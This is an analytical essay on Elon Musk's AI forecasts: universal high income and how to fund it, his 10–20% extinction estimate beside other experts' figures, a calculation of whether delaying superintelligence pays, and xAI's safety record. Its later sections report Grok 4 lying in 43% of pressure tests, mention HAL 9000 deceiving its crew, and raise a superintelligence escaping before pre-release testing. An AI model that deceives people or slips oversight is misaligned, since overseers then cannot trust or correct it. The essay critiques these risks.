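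In a study that Sam Altman backed, low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month worked slightly less and spent most of the money on necessities, according to MishTalk. A permanent income of $50,000 a year, about four times as much, would probably reduce work more. This hardly matters if robots do all the necessary work, but otherwise the cheques would shrink the workforce that has to pay for them. That is a good reason to start with small cheques and raise them as output grows.

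Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that UHI "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". He also denied that AI and robots would produce enough to prevent inflation, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. He is right about a $50,000 income at today's output, although a government that borrows in its own currency would be more likely to cause severe inflation than to default. At three times today's output, he would be much too confident. Musk says that America will go bankrupt from the interest on its debt without AI and robots. That is a reason to want the robots, but it doesn't show that the country could also afford a universal high income.

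Even if the country can afford it, the people who own the robots may not want to share. Vinod Khosla, a technology investor who also expects AI to bring abundance, wrote that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg she worries that the people who benefit from AI will later ask why they have to pay for everyone else's problems. Workers have often won a larger share by refusing to work, but that won't put pressure on owners once nobody needs their labour. Workers would still have votes and vastly outnumber the owners, but they would depend on the government for everything they buy. One reply to Musk's April post, reported by The Washington Times (2026), raised the possibility that a government could withhold payments for political reasons.

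Two of Musk's rivals have said more about where the money would come from. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, which taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could fund. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), Altman now thinks fixed cash payments alone are not enough and would rather give people a stake in AI through a public wealth fund or a share of computing power.

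Dividends from such a fund would grow with AI profits, and a government might find it harder to take away property than to cut a benefit. But the fund would first have to buy its shares with public money or take them from companies as a tax. Altman's plan therefore faces much the same resistance from owners as Amodei's.

### High income and social unrest

On *Moonshots*, Diamandis asked how the world could get to universal high income instead of social unrest. Musk predicted both. He thought so much would change that people would be terrified. He also warned that people who get everything they want may find it isn't the future they wanted, because their jobs will no longer matter. When Diamandis said he worried most about the next three to seven years, Musk agreed that the transition would be "bumpy".

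Musk attributes unrest to fear and lost purpose, since he expects that nobody will starve. His own timetable suggests a more ordinary cause, which is lost income. If AI takes over office work before robots have made goods cheap and before Congress has approved any payments, many people will lose their incomes with nothing to replace them.

Congress can act quickly in an emergency. In 2020 the first pandemic payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after the law passed. But those payments were $1,200 per adult, and the government borrowed the money. A high income for life would need a permanent source of funds, and Congress would find it much harder to agree on one quickly.

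## The 10–20% risk of annihilation: what the number means

Abundance and universal high income both depend on AI staying safe, and Musk puts the chance that it destroys humanity at 10–20%. He first gave that range at the Abundance Summit in March 2024 and later repeated it to other audiences. Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024) covers his appearance on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) covers an interview in Riyadh. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* quotes from his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, and The Singju Post transcribed his interview with Senator Ted Cruz. His fullest recent remarks are in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026).

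| Date | Where | What Musk said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | *All-In* | About 80% for prosperity, 20% for "human annihilation" |
| October 2024 | Riyadh | "Most likely going to be great", but perhaps 10–20% "that it goes bad" |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan | "Only 20 percent chance of annihilation" |
| March 2025 | Ted Cruz | "Maybe 10%" within 10 years, then a glass "80 to 90% full" |
| July 2026 | The Economist | The risk is "not zero" |

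Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor, asked Musk in July whether he still believed the 10–20% figure. He replied that in the long run we're all dead, and described the slow cooling of the universe. He neither repeated nor withdrew the estimate, although a summary published with another transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), reports that he maintained it. In 2023, before he put a number on the risk, he told Sunak it was "not zero".

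The 10–20% range was back in the news on 9 September, when Cruz said on television that Musk had given him that figure, according to Guénet's *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire* (2026). Cruz may have been recalling their 2025 interview, so this is weak evidence of what Musk believes now. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) reports that later that month, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk answered a question about such fears by joking that we are all going to die anyway. In December he named AI, natural disasters and world war as things that could always bring humanity to the brink of extinction, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

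### Which event, and by when

"Annihilation" presumably means that everyone dies. "Goes bad", the phrase Musk used in Riyadh, could cover much more. Sportskeeda reports that he told Rogan one possible outcome was an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone. Most people could survive under such a regime, so it isn't annihilation. But in the same conversation Musk gave the good outcome 80% and annihilation 20%, which leaves no probability for bad outcomes that people survive.

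Musk told Rogan that AI would turn out "either super awesome or super bad" and not in between. This is plausible for an AI with unchecked control of the planet, which would probably either look after people or get rid of them, since caring about them only a little seems less stable. But the AI might instead obey its owners, and the outcome could then be in between, with the owners living in luxury while everyone else depends on their charity.

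The annual risk implied by Musk's figures depends on the period they cover, and of the figures in the table, only the one he gave Cruz has a deadline. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 20% risk is about 2.2%. An average American has roughly a 10% chance of dying from all other causes in the next ten years, so even the low end of Musk's range would make AI about as likely to kill that person in the next decade as everything else combined. Spread over a century, the same 10% risk would be about 0.1% a year.

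A forecaster's number could also mean either the risk if superintelligence arrives or the risk overall. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, should give an overall risk of 10%. For Musk the two numbers are nearly the same, because he is almost sure superintelligence is coming. He told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years.

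### Other people's numbers

Musk has never published a derivation of his estimate, but in 2024 he said that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that AI had a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. He has also said that his own estimate is above 50%, but that he lowers it because colleagues he respects are less worried. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but it means that Musk has adopted a compromise between other people's guesses. If Musk applies Hinton's percentage to ten years instead of 30, as he did with Cruz, he is also predicting a yearly risk about three times as high.

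Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks Musk is far too optimistic. He has put the risk at 99.9% within a hundred years because he thinks nobody can indefinitely control something much smarter than they are. Many other researchers put the risk close to zero. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

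That survey asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than the annihilation Musk gives a 10–20% chance. He told The Economist that humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years, because the gap between AI and people will be far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once feared we would become the AI's pet Labradors, he said Labradors are pretty happy creatures. Some futures that Musk doesn't count as annihilation might therefore count as catastrophes in the survey, and his answer to its question could be much higher than 20%.

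Since Musk first gave his range, people inside the leading AI companies have offered similar ones. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, a safety researcher at Anthropic said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as the next ten years, almost exactly what Musk told Cruz.

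None of these people can check their numbers against past cases, because there are none. The estimates range from near zero to 99.9% because people disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good aims and how many chances there will be to correct it. The difference between 10% and 20% is not meaningful, but anyone who finds 10% plausible has to ask whether the risk is worth taking.

### Whether the gamble is worth taking

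Musk says that the good future is likely enough to outweigh the bad one. One can test this by scoring the good future 1, extinction 0 and a world that stays as it is now *s*, somewhere between them. At a 20% risk, going ahead is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

so it beats the present only if *s* is below 0.8. Put another way, the step up from today's life to abundance must be worth more than a quarter of what we would lose by dying out. At a 10% risk the threshold rises to 0.9, and the step up need be worth only a ninth of the loss.

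People will reasonably disagree about *s*. Someone with a painful terminal illness might take the bet gladly, while a healthy parent in Denmark might not accept a 20% chance of losing the whole family in return for any amount of wealth. Musk's argument also depends on every outcome in the other 80% being great. If a quarter of that 80% were a tyranny no better than extinction, going ahead would be worth only 0.6.

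The more practical alternative is to build superintelligence later. Suppose waiting would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and the delayed future would keep a share *d* of the value it would have had. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × *d*, compared with 0.8 for going ahead now, so waiting is better if *d* is more than 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%.

How long a delay would use up the other 11%? If the only harm from a delay is that some people alive today die before abundance arrives, the answer depends on their death rate, which is just under 0.8% a year.

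| Risk after waiting | Value the delayed future must keep | Longest wait that pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 98.8% | about 1½ years |
| 15% | 94% | about 7½ years |
| 10% | 89% | about 14 years |
| 5% | 84% | about 20 years |

Even if future generations don't count, halving the risk would justify a delay of over a decade. If they do, a much longer delay is worth it, because a civilisation that lasts a million years loses almost nothing by starting a few decades late. The case for hurrying is strongest for someone who wants to see the result in person. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk wants to be there to see it even if it turns out badly.

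A delay has to reduce the risk to be worth anything, though. A ten-year delay could do that if researchers used the time to learn how to control AI, but it might not if only the careful companies stopped and the careless ones caught up.

The calculation also leaves out consent. A 20% chance of killing 8.2 billion people means an expected 1.6 billion deaths, and nearly all of the people at risk have had no say. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of blowing up and killing him. He answered "Yes, but", then said that nothing could be done about AI. Musk may be willing to accept such a risk for himself, as test pilots do, but he would have no right to impose it on everyone else. Tom's Hardware reports that the employee who left Anthropic made much the same complaint, that AI companies are "gambling with our lives".

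His remark about the end of the universe doesn't help. Everyone will die eventually, but a murderer could say the same in court.

### "Join the club"

Musk's main reason for building AI is that he can't stop it. He told The Economist that he stayed out of AI for a long time, and that when he helped found OpenAI, he unintentionally sped AI up. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, which he now considers the leader. He concluded that every path leads to faster AI development, and that one can either be sad about it or "join the club".

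The Economist says that looking on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves [Musk's] own interests". Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development and announced xAI a few months later. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that when he gave the 10–20% figure in Riyadh, xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion.

A person can fear a technology and still build it without contradiction, if they expect to make it safer than it would otherwise be. But this defence works for Musk only if xAI lowers the risk by more than an extra competitor raises it, and OpenAI is a discouraging precedent. The Economist reports that Musk has since lost a court battle with Sam Altman over their time as its co-founders, and he still complains that a non-profit he paid for became an $800 billion company with closed models.

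Musk could not stop AI alone, but the United States and its allies could slow it down if they wanted to, because the industry depends on so few suppliers. Musk told Cruz that the race with China would depend on who controls the factories that make AI chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the most advanced machines those factories need. Musk thinks China is closer than most people realise to making its own machines, so this leverage may not last. Any lasting halt would need China's agreement, which would be very hard to get, though that doesn't make a halt impossible.

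Musk isn't sure he would stop AI if he could. He told The Economist that people should probably leave a stop button alone even if they had one, because he considers abundance the "most likely outcome". But that doesn't settle whether the gamble is worth taking, since the most likely outcome of Russian roulette is also survival.

He does want some checks. In July 2026 he proposed that the leading laboratories hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and that each give its rivals a week or two to test a new model before release. If the rivals found a serious danger and the developer did nothing, they would alert the government, which could restrict the model. Fortune (2026) reports that he didn't want the government to review the models itself. He would include Chinese companies, and he compared the scheme to the film industry's system of rating its own movies.

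In 2023 Musk argued that AI needed a referee, as every sport does. He now wants AI companies to test each other's models, because he doubts that officials understand the technology well enough. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they may also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on each other so that everyone's models come out sooner. The larger weakness is that the testing comes just before release. By then the company may already have been using the model internally for months, and a superintelligence could escape during that time.

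### Truth, curiosity and beauty

Musk's other answer is to give AI the right character. He told The Economist that being "maximally truth-seeking" and curious matters most for making an AI safe, and that he thinks such an AI will foster humanity. In November 2025 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that it should also appreciate beauty. He has long argued that a curious AI would keep people around because humans make the world more interesting.

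The idea combines truth-seeking, which means trying to believe what is true, with honesty, which means telling people what you believe. HAL 9000, Musk's favourite warning, understood its situation well but deceived the crew about it. Honesty would protect people because they could ask an AI what it planned to do and switch it off if they didn't like the answer. That is a good argument for Musk's rule that nobody should force an AI to lie.

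Valuing truth, curiosity or beauty does not by itself make an AI care about people. A poisoner needs accurate knowledge of the human body as much as a doctor does. David Hume argued that no one can work out what to want from facts alone, and philosophers since have made the same point. Curiosity is no safer, since scientists are curious about mice and experiment on them. An AI that found humans fascinating might keep only a few thousand of them, or run unethical experiments on them. An AI with a sense of beauty might prefer the Earth without cities.

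Musk told Rogan that an AI programmed to think misgendering is the worst possible thing might annihilate all humans to make sure it never happened again. He offers this as an argument for truth-seeking, but the fault in his example lies in the AI's values. The AI isn't mistaken about any fact, since killing everyone would end misgendering, and a more accurate picture of the world would only help it carry out the plan.

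Musk seems to partly accept this, because he also told The Economist that we should try to make sure AI "has good values" and cares about humanity. That is the right aim, but safety researchers have been trying to achieve it for years, and he didn't say how.

### How truthful Grok has been

xAI has had the chance to try out Musk's method on Grok, which he described to Rogan as "aspirationally" a maximally truth-seeking AI, even when the truth is politically incorrect. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. That same month, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering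 questions on controversial subjects. A search for the truth about immigration or the Middle East should not start with the opinions of the man who owns the company.

These failures were far less serious than annihilation, and xAI corrected them within days, but they show how easily a few lines of instructions can change an AI's behaviour in ways its makers didn't intend. Around the start of 2026, Grok also produced sexualised images of real women and of children at users' request, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. That had little to do with truth, but xAI failed to anticipate an obvious misuse, which gives little confidence that it will anticipate subtler ones.

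The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter that Musk signed, gave xAI a D for safety in both July and December 2025, below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

xAI's own risk management framework, published in August 2025, sets a limit on lying. It uses a test called MASK, which puts a model under pressure to say something false and checks whether it contradicts what it otherwise claims to believe. The framework allows xAI to release a model if it lies in fewer than half of the cases. Grok 4 lied in 43% of them, and so passed.
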